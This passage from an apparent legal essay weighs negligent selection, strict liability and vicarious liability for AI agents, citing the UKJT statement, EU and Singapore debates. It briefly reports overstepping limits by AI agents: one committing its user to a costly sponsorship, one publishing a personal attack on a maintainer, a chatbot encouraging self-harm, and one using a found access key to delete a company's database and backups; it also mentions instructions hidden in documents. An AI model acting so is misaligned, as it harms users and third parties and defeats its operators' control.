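The UKJT recognised in its draft statement of January 2026 that this is difficult in practice. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* reports its view that AI outputs can be hard to predict beforehand and hard to explain afterwards. Depending on the context, it expected courts either to accept that there is a limit to the due diligence and monitoring anyone can reasonably expect of a professional, or to decide that the professional should not have used AI at all. The consultant would win in the first case and lose in the second, perhaps after doing the same checks. The severity of the possible harm seems the most sensible way to choose between the two. If a professional cannot find out how an agent behaves, that is a much stronger reason to keep it from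 handling drug doses than to keep it from sorting receipts.

### When not using AI is the mistake

A duty to check could make people too cautious, since the safest way to avoid liability for a bad agent is to use none. The UKJT's view that a professional can also be negligent for failing to use AI partly offsets this. One of its examples is a solicitor in a large commercial case who fails to advise the client that it may wish to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing large volumes of documents. Another, which Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports, is an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud when there are too many similar transactions for people to practically review one by one. A third is a radiologist who fails to use a system that could have detected a cancer.

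A&O Shearman notes that this part of the statement has caused surprise, because one might expect professionals to use their own judgement when choosing between tools that can all do the job properly. The firm takes the radiologist example to suggest that liability is likely only where the choice could make a major difference to the outcome, though it accepts that the choice would matter less in some of the other examples.

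If the UKJT is right, a good check has to compare the agent with whatever the principal would otherwise use. Suppose the consultant finds that an agent gets one order in 100 wrong, while the client's human buyers get three in 100 wrong. If the consultant rejected the agent because of its error rate without looking at the buyers' error rate, the check would be incomplete.

This protection against excessive caution applies only in some cases. The consultant's client can complain if the consultant does not use a better tool, because the consultant owes it a service. The yoghurt supplier cannot complain if the wholesale firm keeps a careless human buyer, even if an AI agent would have sent it fewer wrong orders. For firms that use agents in their own business, the pressure to adopt a better agent has to come mostly from cost and competition.

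### When the principal is the one who loses

The rule on contributory negligence already requires courts to assess how carefully a person used AI, at least when that person is claiming damages. Mishcon de Reya notes that the UKJT added a discussion of the rule to its final statement after leaving it out of the draft. A court can reduce the damages by as much as it thinks "just and equitable", based on how much the claimant was at fault and how far that fault contributed to the harm, but it can't reduce them to zero on this ground. If the wholesale firm loses $10,000 of yoghurt in its own cold store and a court finds it one-fifth responsible, it recovers $8,000 from a system provider that is otherwise liable.

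Besides the driver who knowingly follows a hazardous route, the UKJT mentions a user who does not follow the instructions and warnings supplied with an AI system, and one who does not intervene when errors first appear. It expects courts to find commercial users at fault more readily than non-commercial ones. That would suit a duty that varies with the principal's position. A wholesale firm can reasonably be expected to read a system provider's list of known faults and compare it with its own products, but someone who has an agent buy the weekly groceries is less likely to understand such a list.

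A supporter of the duty could argue that if a court may consider how carefully the firm used its agent when the yoghurt spoils in the firm's own store, it seems inconsistent to ignore the same carelessness when the supplier bears the loss. This comparison gives the duty some support, but a court can cut a claimant's damages without finding that the claimant owed anyone a duty. The UKJT's examples also involve people who ignored something in front of them, such as a warning or a first mistake. They are good evidence that principals should read the instructions and act on early errors, but weaker evidence that principals should run tests to find faults that nobody has yet mentioned.

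### Carrying the rules for human agents over to software

Some legal scholars have considered what the American rules on careless hiring would mean for AI agents, and Gabison and Xian apply those rules fairly directly. On their account, a principal can be liable for negligently selecting an AI agent even if the task is not especially risky. An agent may suit one task and not another, so the principal has to judge it against the particular job. It also matters what the agent is told. A human buyer may realise that the firm's price list is confidential, but an AI agent may pass it on unless somebody has clearly told it not to.

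Gabison and Xian also consider agents that choose other agents. Suppose a wholesale firm's ordering agent hands price comparisons to a second agent that nobody at the firm has heard of. They think the firm's choice of the ordering agent falls under negligent selection, but the ordering agent's choice of a helper more likely falls under negligent supervision. The firm would then have to show that it took reasonable care over which helpers its agent could use, but not that it had vetted every one. This seems a workable answer to the problem in *Alonzo*, where judges disagreed about how far down the chain Menholt Farms should have looked. The firm cannot examine an agent that its own agent picks mid-task, but it may be able to block outside agents or limit what they can see.

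Gabison and Xian do not fully support the duty. They acknowledge that users may struggle to tell whether an agent has a dangerous defect and may be unable to fix one they find, although they could still decline to use the agent or restrict what it does.

Kolt is more cautious about the legal source. He says he is using agency law as a model for new rules, not applying it directly to AI agents. He finds section 7.05 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency useful because it makes principals liable for more than the acts they authorise. He suggests a comparable rule could cover those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. He would divide liability among them according to how well each could have prevented the harm and what resources each has to remedy it. Their ability to prevent harm depends partly on whether they have access to safety test results and can alter the agent. The wholesale firm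 would then be liable for the spending limit it set, but hardly for how the developer trained the model.

Section 7.05, the rule for human agents, covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt is unsure that this limit is appropriate for AI agents whose behaviour is highly unpredictable. Removing the limit would help some victims, but it would not fit easily with a duty to check, because no check can look for harm that nobody could foresee. A principal would then sometimes have to pay however careful it had been, so the rule would no longer be only a duty to take care.

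Kolt also considers what standard of care should apply. The Restatement requires a human agent to act with the care and competence that agents normally show in similar circumstances, taking account of any special skills. By analogy, an AI agent that a company has adapted to a particular field should meet a higher standard than a general-purpose agent doing the same work. Kolt finds this reasonable at first glance, because people should expect more of a more capable agent, but he worries that well-resourced developers such as OpenAI and Google might avoid building specialised agents to escape the higher standard. That would leave the work to companies with less money, which may build less reliable agents.

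Kolt's standard concerns how well the agent performs, but it would probably affect what a principal has to check. A wholesale firm that buys an agent sold for food ordering has some reason to expect that it can distinguish a case from a single pot, while a firm that gives the same job to a general-purpose assistant has to check this itself. If the law required less testing of specialised agents, firms would have a reason to buy them, which would be unfortunate if Kolt is right about who would build them.

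### Who controlled what

Yao starts from the interaction between the person and the agent, and mainly asks how far the person controlled what the agent did, what they authorised, who relied on whose expertise, and whether the agent departed from the job. In one of the paper's four cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

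Yao compares someone in Heyneman's position to a client who hires an independent contractor. Heyneman chose only the goal, so he should not automatically be liable for the means the agent chose. Liability would fall more naturally on a developer or deployer that let the agent negotiate and make commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. Heyneman might share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to make contracts or payments.

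In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers relied on ChatGPT and filed a brief citing court decisions it had invented. Yao thinks a professional who relies on an AI system's advice has a duty to question it, as a doctor should question a consultant's odd recommendation. The developer may share liability if its interface presented the invented cases as if it had retrieved them from a database, but most of the blame falls on the lawyers if the interface warned that the citations needed checking.

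In a third case, a companion chatbot gradually begins to encourage a vulnerable user to harm themselves, although nobody asked it to. Yao treats this as a complete departure from the job, as when an employee abandons a delivery to pursue private business, so the user bears no liability and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. Liability is less clear in the last case. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its contribution. Its operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to write code and to blog, and had not read the post. For Yao, the operator's liability depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs.

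This approach only partly supports a duty to check. It often moves liability from the user to the developer or deployer, and where the user does share the blame, it is usually because of something they already knew, not something they would have learned from a test. But comparing the user to a contractor's client gives the duty more support. The client generally escapes liability for the contractor's wrongs, but section 411 still requires care in choosing the contractor, at least where there is a risk of physical harm. A user who benefits from the same protection can hardly object to taking similar care in choosing an agent.

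A business's role also matters. If the wholesale firm only tells a finished product to keep the shelves full, it resembles Heyneman. If it also sets the agent's budget and turns off the approval step, it is a deployer that decided what the agent could do, and Yao's argument counts against it.

### What became of the European proposal

The European Union considered special liability rules for AI earlier than most. In December 2019, an independent group of experts set up by the European Commission published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. According to CR-online's *Expert Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence in the EU*, the group was concerned that features of the new technologies can make it harder for victims to claim compensation, and that existing law sometimes allocates liability unfairly or inefficiently. The group recommended changes to EU and national law.

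The Commission later proposed an AI Liability Directive, but announced its withdrawal on 11 February 2025. Vos explains that the EU is relying instead on its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, which extends "product" to cover software and AI systems. Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, so it is little help to someone who complains that a firm chose a sound product for the wrong job. National law therefore still largely determines whether a European principal must pay for a careless choice of agent.

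### Can anyone carelessly hire a piece of software?

An obvious objection is that negligent hiring law is about people. Gabison and Xian accept that current AI agents cannot give the consent that an agency relationship needs. If this means nobody can hire an AI agent, negligent hiring law seems not to apply.

The usual reply is that the duty concerns the principal's conduct, so the agent's legal status does not matter. People can be careless in choosing a ladder or a van, though neither is a legal person. The UKJT takes a similar view. It describes AI used by a professional as a tool, and treats the decision whether and how to use it like the same decision about any other tool. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) makes a related point that when a chatbot makes a false statement, the negligence may lie less in the output than in human decisions about design,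 testing and deployment.

Treating an AI agent as a tool answers the objection, but it somewhat weakens the case for checking. Buyers generally trust the makers of tools. A warehouse that buys a forklift from a reputable manufacturer reads the manual and trains its drivers, but nobody expects it to test the steel. If an AI agent is just a tool, the wholesale firm could say that it bought from a well-known system provider, followed the instructions and had no reason to do more. In the human cases, employers have to do more than that for some jobs, because applicants for the same post can differ greatly.

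The law treats an AI agent as a tool, like a forklift, but its performance can vary somewhat as job applicants' does. The same product may handle one firm's orders well and another's badly because the second firm sells yoghurt in single pots, trays and cases, and its staff use those words loosely. The provider's tests may not reveal this problem, but a short trial on the firm's past orders might. The argument about tools is enough to show that a principal can be at fault for choosing an agent carelessly. To justify requiring a trial, supporters of the duty also need evidence that agents' performance varies in this way from task to task.

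### Losses outside the duty

The more serious difficulty is that English negligence law often gives no claim for purely financial loss. HSF Kramer reports that the UKJT said in its draft statement that a claimant with only a financial loss needs a special relationship with the defendant, in which one of them assumed a responsibility to the other. The important examples it gave were chatbots that make false statements and professionals who use AI.

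The yoghurt supplier does not obviously fit either example. The wholesale firm sent it orders, but never undertook to look after its finances or to consider its interests when choosing software. Even if the supplier proved that the firm skipped every sensible check and that a check would have prevented the loss, it might still recover nothing in negligence because the firm owed it no duty of care.

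The supplier might do better to argue that the order was a careless statement. The UKJT thinks a business would generally be liable for negligent statements by a chatbot that it held out as communicating on its behalf. An order for 400 cases goes out in the firm's name to one known supplier, and the firm intends the supplier to act on it. That is closer to an assumption of responsibility than choosing software is. A Canadian court has held an airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer, but there is no English authority on whether an AI system can make a statement on someone's behalf. A judge might also see the order as an offer to buy and leave the matter to contract law. *Who pays when AI gets it wrong?* (2026) points out that the UKJT's statement does not cover how contracts are formed with AI.

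People further away have even less chance of a successful claim. If the supplier sends 400 cases to the wholesale firm by mistake, several cafés may have no yoghurt to sell that morning. They have never dealt with the wholesale firm, and it could not have listed them in advance. A&O Shearman observes that English courts are very reluctant to find a duty to an indeterminate class of people. Its point is about developers of general-purpose models, but the cafés would face much the same reluctance, because otherwise one wrong order could lead to claims from all the cafés' customers too.

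Courts readily find a duty when carelessness causes physical injury. If a firm let an agent direct its forklifts and one hit a visiting driver, the driver would not need to show a special relationship with the firm. The duty to check is therefore strongest for agents that can injure people, and much less certain for agents that buy, negotiate, write code or answer customers, whose mistakes mostly cost money. The main exception is for clients of professionals. A purchasing consultant, for example, has taken on a responsibility to the client, so the duty can cover the client's financial loss.

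Contracts can fill some of the gap. The UKJT expects them to be the main way of allocating liability among the businesses that supply and use AI, and its draft suggested that cases needing a separate negligence analysis may be rare. The supplier could add a term requiring any customer who orders through an AI agent to pay for returning wrong deliveries. A large supplier could probably insist on this, but a small dairy that sells most of its yoghurt to one wholesaler may not dare to ask. The cafés have no contract with the wholesaler, so they have nowhere to put such a term.

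A legislature could go further and make principals liable for financial losses that a reasonable check would have prevented. It would have to decide who could claim. It could limit claims to the people and businesses that an agent deals with directly, which would include the yoghurt supplier but not the cafés.

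## The case for making principals answer whether or not they checked

Even if the wholesale firm does everything a duty to check could require and gets the agent's error rate down to 2%, the agent still sends 40 wrong orders a year. On a stricter view, the firm should pay for those orders too, because it chose to use the agent and keeps the savings in staff time. This would be strict liability, which does not depend on proof of carelessness, so a court would not need to ask how well the firm vetted the agent.

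In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders come close to this view. They argue that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. A company must honour contracts that a human agent signs in its name, and it is liable for inaccuracies in summaries its human writers produce. They see no reason for the law to treat the company differently when software does the same work. They warn that letting companies blame faulty AI would give them an extra reason to replace their writers, lawyers and doctors with software, because it would cost less and they would not have to pay for its mistakes.

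### Careful firms that use an agent too much

Steven Shavell set out an economic argument in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). The number of accidents depends on both how carefully people do something and how much they do it. A careful driver who drives twice as far will have roughly twice as many accidents. A negligence rule gives the driver a reason to take care but not to drive less, because somebody else pays for the accidents that happen despite reasonable care.

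The same thing can happen with stock orders. If the agent gets 2% of orders wrong and each mistake costs the supplier $3,000, the supplier loses an average of $60 per order. Suppose 1,500 of the firm's 2,000 orders are routine, and the agent saves $40 of a clerk's time on each. The other 500 are long and complicated, and the agent saves $100 on each. For simplicity, suppose also that the clerk would make hardly any mistakes.

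| | Duty to check | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the firm gives the agent | 2,000 | 500 |
| Staff time saved | $110,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of wrong orders | $120,000 | $30,000 |
| Who bears that cost | Supplier | Firm |
| Result for the two businesses together | $10,000 loss | $20,000 gain |

If the firm only has to take reasonable care, it gives the agent every order, because every order saves it something. Each routine order saves the firm $40 on average but costs the supplier $60. Under strict liability, the firm has to pay for wrong orders even if it took care, so it keeps the agent for the complicated orders and hands the routine ones back to the clerk. These figures leave out the $5,000 trial, but the firm would still benefit from running it. Without the trial, the error rate would be 3%, and the firm would pay $15,000 for five more mistakes on 500 orders.

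A judge applying a negligence rule could in theory reach the same result by deciding that it was careless to use the agent for routine orders at all. But the judge would have to know what the firm saves on each kind of order, and courts seldom ask whether a carefully performed activity was worth doing, such as whether a careful driver needed to make the trip. A court is also unlikely to hear about every small precaution, such as how the clerk words an instruction. A firm that pays for all its agent's mistakes has a reason to consider when the agent is worth using and which precautions to take, even if a court would not examine those choices.

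The supplier also has much less to prove under strict liability. It would have to show that the firm's agent sent the order, that the order was wrong and what it cost, but not what a reasonable firm would have tested. This matters a lot when the claim is for $3,000 and an expert witness costs more. If suppliers rarely find it worthwhile to prove carelessness, careless firms will rarely have to pay damages, and a duty to check may lead to less checking than strict liability would.

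The argument has limits. It assumes that only the firm can prevent the loss, but a sales manager at the supplier could query an order for 400 cases with a two-minute phone call, and has less reason to do so if the firm always pays. Courts could reduce the damages of a supplier that ignored an obvious slip, though this would bring back part of the inquiry into fault. If human buyers get 3% of orders wrong and the firm doesn't have to pay for those mistakes, a strict rule for AI agents alone would encourage the firm to go back to human buyers even when they make more mistakes than the agent. And a firm with $50,000 in assets can't pay much more than that under any rule.

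Finally, the supplier does business with the firm, so it may be able to raise its prices to cover the returns. If it can, the firm already pays for its agent's mistakes. The economic case is therefore strongest for people who have no dealings with the principal and so can't recover their losses through higher prices, such as the owner of a parked van that an AI-controlled forklift hits.

### Blaming the AI

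Most of the legal developments that seem to support this view only stop a company from arguing in its defense that its AI acted on its own. They leave open whether a company that took proper care has to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a customer they could claim a bereavement discount after buying the ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused the refund, arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, rejected this argument and held the airline as responsible for its chatbot as for the rest of its website. But the customer won on a claim of negligent misrepresentation, and the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An airline with good evidence of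 testing might still have had a defence. Schneier and Sanders themselves say the case may set a precedent that companies have a duty of care for how their chatbots perform, so it supports a duty to check at least as much as it supports strict liability.

A Munich court went somewhat further in June 2026, when it held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that appear with its search results. Google had argued that users can check the answers themselves and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". This reasoning treats the summaries as Google's own statements and does not depend on whether Google built the system carelessly. But the ruling was about whose words they were, and it does not imply that every company must pay damages for every mistake its AI makes. Google also developed,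 supplied and deployed the system itself, while a wholesale firm that buys an agent from someone else has far less control over it.

The ruling does illustrate the economic argument. Schneier and Sanders cite tests in which about 10% of the summaries contained mistakes, and calculate that more than 5 trillion searches a year would produce 16,000 faulty summaries every second. That calculation assumes every search produces a summary, so the true figure must be lower. Still, a company working at that scale can do a lot of harm even if it is fairly careful. Schneier and Sanders accept that the ruling could be devastating for the product, but would welcome it if it forced Google to make such errors extremely rare.

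California's AB 316, the 2025 statute that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, is not a strict liability law. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (the share of the blame that belongs to others). The wholesale firm could not defend itself in a Californian court by saying that the agent decided on 400 cases by itself, but it could argue that nobody would have foreseen the mistake, or that the supplier should have queried the order. The supplier would also still have to establish a claim.

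Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, attacked the same excuse at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson regards human-sounding language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson argued that when a tool has only carried out its user's instruction, people do not treat the tool as the problem. He also said that when AI companies had claimed a system had escaped human control, the records of its instructions and actions later showed that it had been doing what it was told.

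This is persuasive when an agent did as it was told. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes a case that fits less well. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, ran into a problem with its login credentials. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The agent broke PocketOS's safety rules, but Brinsa points out that it used only access that people had left open to it. If principals answer for the access they allow as well as the instructions they give, they will answer for nearly everything an agent can do, which comes close to strict liability.

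Ferguson did not go that far. He was speaking at a conference, no rule or court decision supported his remarks, and he thinks it is too early for new laws. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, notes that Reuters took the remarks to be about developers who instruct agents, but Hennis thinks the logic applies to anyone who gives the instruction, including a deployer's staff. Ferguson's earlier record also suggests that he cares about fault. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. According to Brinsa, Ferguson thought such a company should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the tool to break the law. That is much closer to the test for negligent selection than to strict liability.

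Taking away the excuse does not give the victim a claim. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, yet leave nobody liable under existing law. The main American hacking statute, for instance, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when nobody asked the agent to break in. Supporters of strict liability want to close this gap by letting the victim claim from the principal without proving that anybody intended the harm or was careless.

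### When the agent's order is the firm's contract

How carefully a principal chose its agent already makes no difference in contract law, so if a court attributes the order for 400 cases to the firm, the firm owes the price. The yoghurt supplier would then get much of what strict liability would give it, without any new law.

In the United States, the E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers "electronic agents", which it defines as automated means that can start an action or respond to records without a person reviewing each step. The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks this definition is broad enough to include modern AI agents. Under the Act, nobody can deny a contract legal effect merely because an electronic agent took part in making it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A company therefore can't escape a contract its AI agent made simply because no human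 read it. But the Act doesn't specify when an agent's action is attributable to someone, so courts have to work that out from other law.

Agency law offers one way to make principals answer whether or not they checked. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent can bind a principal whose own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for it. Suppose the wholesale firm writes to its suppliers that an automated system will send its orders from Monday, but privately tells the agent never to spend more than $5,000. If a court applied the rule by analogy, the firm could not rely on the private limit against a supplier who had seen only the letter. An order for ten times the usual quantity would be a harder case, because a supplier might not reasonably believe that the firm had authorised it.

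*Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore case about a trading program that sold at about 250 times the market rate, raised the related question of whether a mistake could undo the trades. The fault began at the exchange, which had failed to update security credentials and so cut its systems off from outside price data. The majority considered only what the other side's programmer knew when he wrote the program. On that basis it let the trades stand, and the exchange bore the consequences of its own fault. Applied to the yoghurt order, this test would usually favour the supplier, because whoever wrote its order-reading software some years ago can't have known that the firm's agent would confuse 40 with 400.

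The dissenting judge thought it wrong to let "the unknown activities of two computers in the middle of the night" settle the matter. His test was whether any reasonable trader would recognise the mistake as a gross error. A price 250 times too high would meet that test, but a quantity ten times too large might not, since a café could be ordering for a festival. IMDA points out that this approach reduces commercial certainty, because the outcome depends on what a judge finds commercially reasonable. IMDA also sees a risk in the majority's test, which is based on a programmer's intentions. AI agents make choices that no programmer considered, so that test may let the people in control of an agent disclaim whatever it did unexpectedly.

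The outcome for the firm therefore depends largely on which test a court applies, and very little on how well the firm vetted the agent. Attribution helps the supplier who received the order, but not the cafés that had no yoghurt to sell or anyone an agent injures.

### The clerk, the agent and the hospital

Vicarious liability would be the most direct legal way to make principals answer whether or not they checked, but the UKJT rules it out because an AI system is not a legal person.

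If an employee at the wholesale firm carelessly drives a forklift into a visitor, the firm pays, however well it chose and trained the driver. If an AI agent steers the forklift and makes the same mistake, the visitor has to prove that the firm, or somebody else in the chain, was careless. The firm may therefore reduce its legal exposure by replacing the driver with software, without making the warehouse any safer, an incentive that worries Schneier and Sanders.

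The legal scholar Anat Lior proposed to remove the difference. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) compares AI systems with several things, including products, animals and electronic persons, and concludes that the best comparison is with a human agent. Lior would therefore hold the principal strictly liable, as an employer is for its employees. English law could not adopt this rule just by extending vicarious liability, if the UKJT is right, but a legislature could impose the same liability without declaring software a person.

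A court would have to decide how closely to copy the rule for employers. An employer pays only when the employee did something wrong, usually by being careless. If the court copied that rule closely, the wholesale firm would pay when its agent did something that would have been careless in a human. It would pay if the agent read 40 as 400, but not if the agent ordered the usual amount of ice cream just before an unexpectedly cold week. The court would examine what the agent did rather than what the firm found out beforehand. Under full strict liability, the court would examine neither, and the firm might have to pay for the ice cream too if somebody else lost money on it.

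English law holds some principals liable even when they chose carefully, because a few duties are non-delegable. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes an example from the UKJT. An NHS trust, a public body that runs English hospitals, buys an AI diagnostic tool and uses it in patient care. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer, because the trust took on the patient's care and diagnosis is an essential part of that care. Mishcon de Reya reads the UKJT's statement to mean that the trust is likely to be liable even if it wasn't negligent in allowing the use of AI.

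Liability is less clear when nobody was negligent. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, summarise the rule from *Woodland v Essex County Council*, a 2013 UK Supreme Court decision. If a party with a non-delegable duty outsources an integral part of its functions, it is liable for harm caused by the other party's negligence in performing them. But a diagnostic tool may miss a tumour even though the trust chose it well, the radiologist used it properly and the developer tested it thoroughly. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), when a clinician reasonably relies on an AI output that turns out to be wrong, the defendant will argue that there was no breach of duty, and the patient may have to consider a claim against the companies that developed or supplied the tool.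 A non-delegable duty therefore prevents the hospital from using its careful choice as a defence when somebody else was careless, but it may not make the hospital liable for every error.

These duties are also rare. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin mention prisons, care homes and schools. Mandagere adds an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and certain operations that endanger people on the highway. Most protect someone who depends on the defendant for safety. A patient can't choose which software reads the scan. The yoghurt supplier can't choose the firm's agent either, but it can refuse the firm's orders. A court would be unlikely to treat it like the patient.

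### What worried the lawyers in Singapore

The working group behind IMDA's discussion paper debated strict liability without reaching agreement. Members first considered having a defined group, such as the developer, the system provider and the deployer, share liability. A victim could claim against any of them, and they would then divide the cost, partly according to how much each controlled. Because that could take a long time, the group also considered naming one actor to compensate the victim first and recover from the rest later. It suggested choosing that actor by its financial capability or its closeness to the harm, but these criteria can lead to different choices. For example, the wholesale firm is closest to its supplier, but the developer has far more money.

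Members in favour stressed compensation. Under strict liability, victims would no longer have to establish whether the training, the system design or the deployment was at fault. That technical dispute would shift to the businesses that understand the technology. Some members also expected people to use agents with more confidence, and businesses to build better safeguards and limit their products to clearer purposes.

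Opponents worried that strict liability would leave principals with open-ended exposure. It has traditionally applied to dangerous activities and defective products, whose scope is fairly clear, while harm from an AI agent may spread widely and unpredictably. The group discussed *Rylands v Fletcher*, the nineteenth-century English case in which water from a reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. The case made landowners liable without fault when something dangerous they had brought onto their land escaped. Some members thought this was a useful comparison for an agent's unexpected behaviour, but others hesitated to call agents dangerous. How well the comparison fits probably depends on the agent. It fits poorly for software that can only order dairy products from six suppliers. An assistant with access to its user's whole computer and the internet is harder to classify, because the damage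 it might do has no clear limit.

Another complaint was that strict liability discourages responsible behaviour by treating businesses that invest in testing and safeguards the same as those that don't. It does treat them the same after any one accident, but over a year a firm whose testing prevents errors pays less. A firm with a 3% error rate on 2,000 orders would pay $180,000, while one that tested its agent and cut the rate to 2% would pay $120,000. The complaint is stronger where testing does little to prevent harm, because a careful firm then pays nearly as much as a careless one and has also paid for the tests. Some members thought the equal treatment was fair in any case, because a business that deploys an agent knows that agents are unpredictable, and taking care should not by itself free it from liability.

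The group also feared that users would become careless if liability moved away from them. This is a reason not to make developers and providers pay for everything, but it hardly applies if the principal who uses the agent pays. In that case, however, the developer has less reason to fix its model's mistakes, unless its customers can claim the money back or take their business elsewhere.

Members considered several compromises. A law could limit strict liability to high-risk uses or to dealings between businesses and consumers, cap the amount, or cut liability off after one or two "hops" from the agent. With a limit of one hop, the yoghurt supplier could claim from the wholesale firm but the cafés could not. With two, some of the cafés might be able to. The law could also keep the fault requirement but presume carelessness until the defendant disproves it, roughly as German law does for people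 who work under a principal's direction. None of these would remove differences in bargaining power. A supermarket chain could still refuse to keep stocking a small dairy's products unless the dairy gave up its claims over wrong orders.

### Why a firm would still check

Under strict liability, a firm could no longer use a competence check as a defence against the supplier, but the check would still save it money because it would not have to pay for mistakes caught in testing. Strict liability may even improve testing. Under the German rule, a firm can win the case with good test records. If the firm has to pay regardless, a test is worth its cost only if it reduces mistakes or shows which tasks the agent should not be given.

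Vetting could also affect punitive damages, which American courts sometimes award on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct. Under section 909 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, one ground for awarding them against a principal is that the principal recklessly employed or retained an unfit agent. The drafters had human agents in mind. If courts applied the same rule to software, a firm that had run a sensible trial would pay compensation and probably nothing more. A firm that had kept using an agent after a string of serious errors might pay much more, though few firms would face punitive damages over something as minor as a misdirected grocery order.

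Insurers would pay for many of an agent's mistakes, so they have their own reasons to ask about checks. A firm may not know now whether it has any cover. Clyde & Co warns healthcare insurers about "silent AI", meaning policies that don't clearly include or exclude losses from AI-assisted decisions, and a wholesale business's policy could have the same gap. A firm that must pay regardless of fault has a strong reason to settle whether it is covered before it uses the agent, and an insurer asked to cover the agent explicitly will probably want to know its error rate.

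The firm may also be able to recover some of the cost from the agent's supplier or developer. In the hospital example, Clyde & Co expects the trust to rely on an indemnity, a promise in the purchase contract that the supplier will cover such losses. Without one, the trust could seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which lets a person liable for damage recover part of the cost from others liable for the same damage. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin caution that such a claim depends on the usual analysis of causation and contributory negligence, and that a contract may limit or exclude it.

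Test results would be useful evidence here. If the wholesale firm can show that the agent handled its past orders correctly in March and began to misread quantities the day after the provider changed the model, it has a reasonable case against the provider. But if the firm's own trial showed the agent confusing cases with single pots and the firm switched it on anyway, it will find it hard to persuade anyone that the provider should pay.

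## The case for leaving the checking to developers, certifiers and insurers

Suppose a million households let the same AI agent buy their groceries, and the agent sometimes reads "a dozen eggs" as a dozen boxes. If each household spent an hour testing the agent first, the testing would take about 500 years of full-time work in total, and many households would find the same fault, which none of them could repair. The system provider could find it with one test and correct it for everybody.

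A third view is that the companies that make agents, and specialists who certify or insure them, should do most of the checking. The idea comes from the economics of accidents. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that the law should make whoever can avoid a kind of accident most cheaply bear its cost. Most people and firms that use agents cannot inspect or retrain the model. If the law makes them pay for the model's faults, they can do little to reduce what they pay except use the agent less.

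The party that can prevent a mistake at the lowest cost may differ from one mistake to the next. The developer can best teach a model the difference between a case of yoghurt and a single pot, while the system provider can make the agent ask for confirmation before it places an unusually large order. But the wholesale firm decides whether to turn off that confirmation step, and the supplier could phone to check an order for 400 cases. The argument therefore fits faults in the product better than mistakes in how somebody used it.

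### Controls that work on software

Some supporters of this view doubt that the law on human agents is a good guide. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, take a list of problems from agency law, such as agents that exceed their authority, but look for solutions in software engineering. An employer can control a human buyer with pay and the threat of dismissal, which have no effect on software. But programs usually deal with each other through application programming interfaces (APIs), which accept only certain kinds of request. If the wholesale firm's purchasing system rejects any order above 60 cases, the agent cannot use it to order 400. Desai and Riedl think such controls are "arguably stronger" than the law's ways of disciplining a human agent.

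They also rely on value alignment, which means training a model to behave as people want. They think developers should include a human agent's duties to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, which computer science has so far neglected. They also want AI agents to explain themselves, so that users can stop an action beforehand or correct a mistake afterwards.

An API is a good defence only if the agent has to go through it. An agent that can also send emails could order 400 cases that way. At PocketOS, the car-rental software company that lost its database, the agent had found a valid access key, so the technical controls did not block the deletion. Somebody also has to set the 60-case limit, and the wholesale firm knows far more about its yoghurt sales than the API's designer does.

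In one of Desai and Riedl's own examples, the principal did a lot of checking. He was an entrepreneur who used AI tools to set up a shopping site, produce advertisements and serve customers. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honoured them, and he kept testing it to prevent further errors.

### When several companies shape one agent

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, doubt the comparison with human agents for a different reason. Agency law assumes that one principal instructs one agent, although either may be part of a longer chain. But every company in the chain behind an AI agent shapes its behaviour, and the user cannot see or change most of what those companies did. Outsiders can also influence the agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads.

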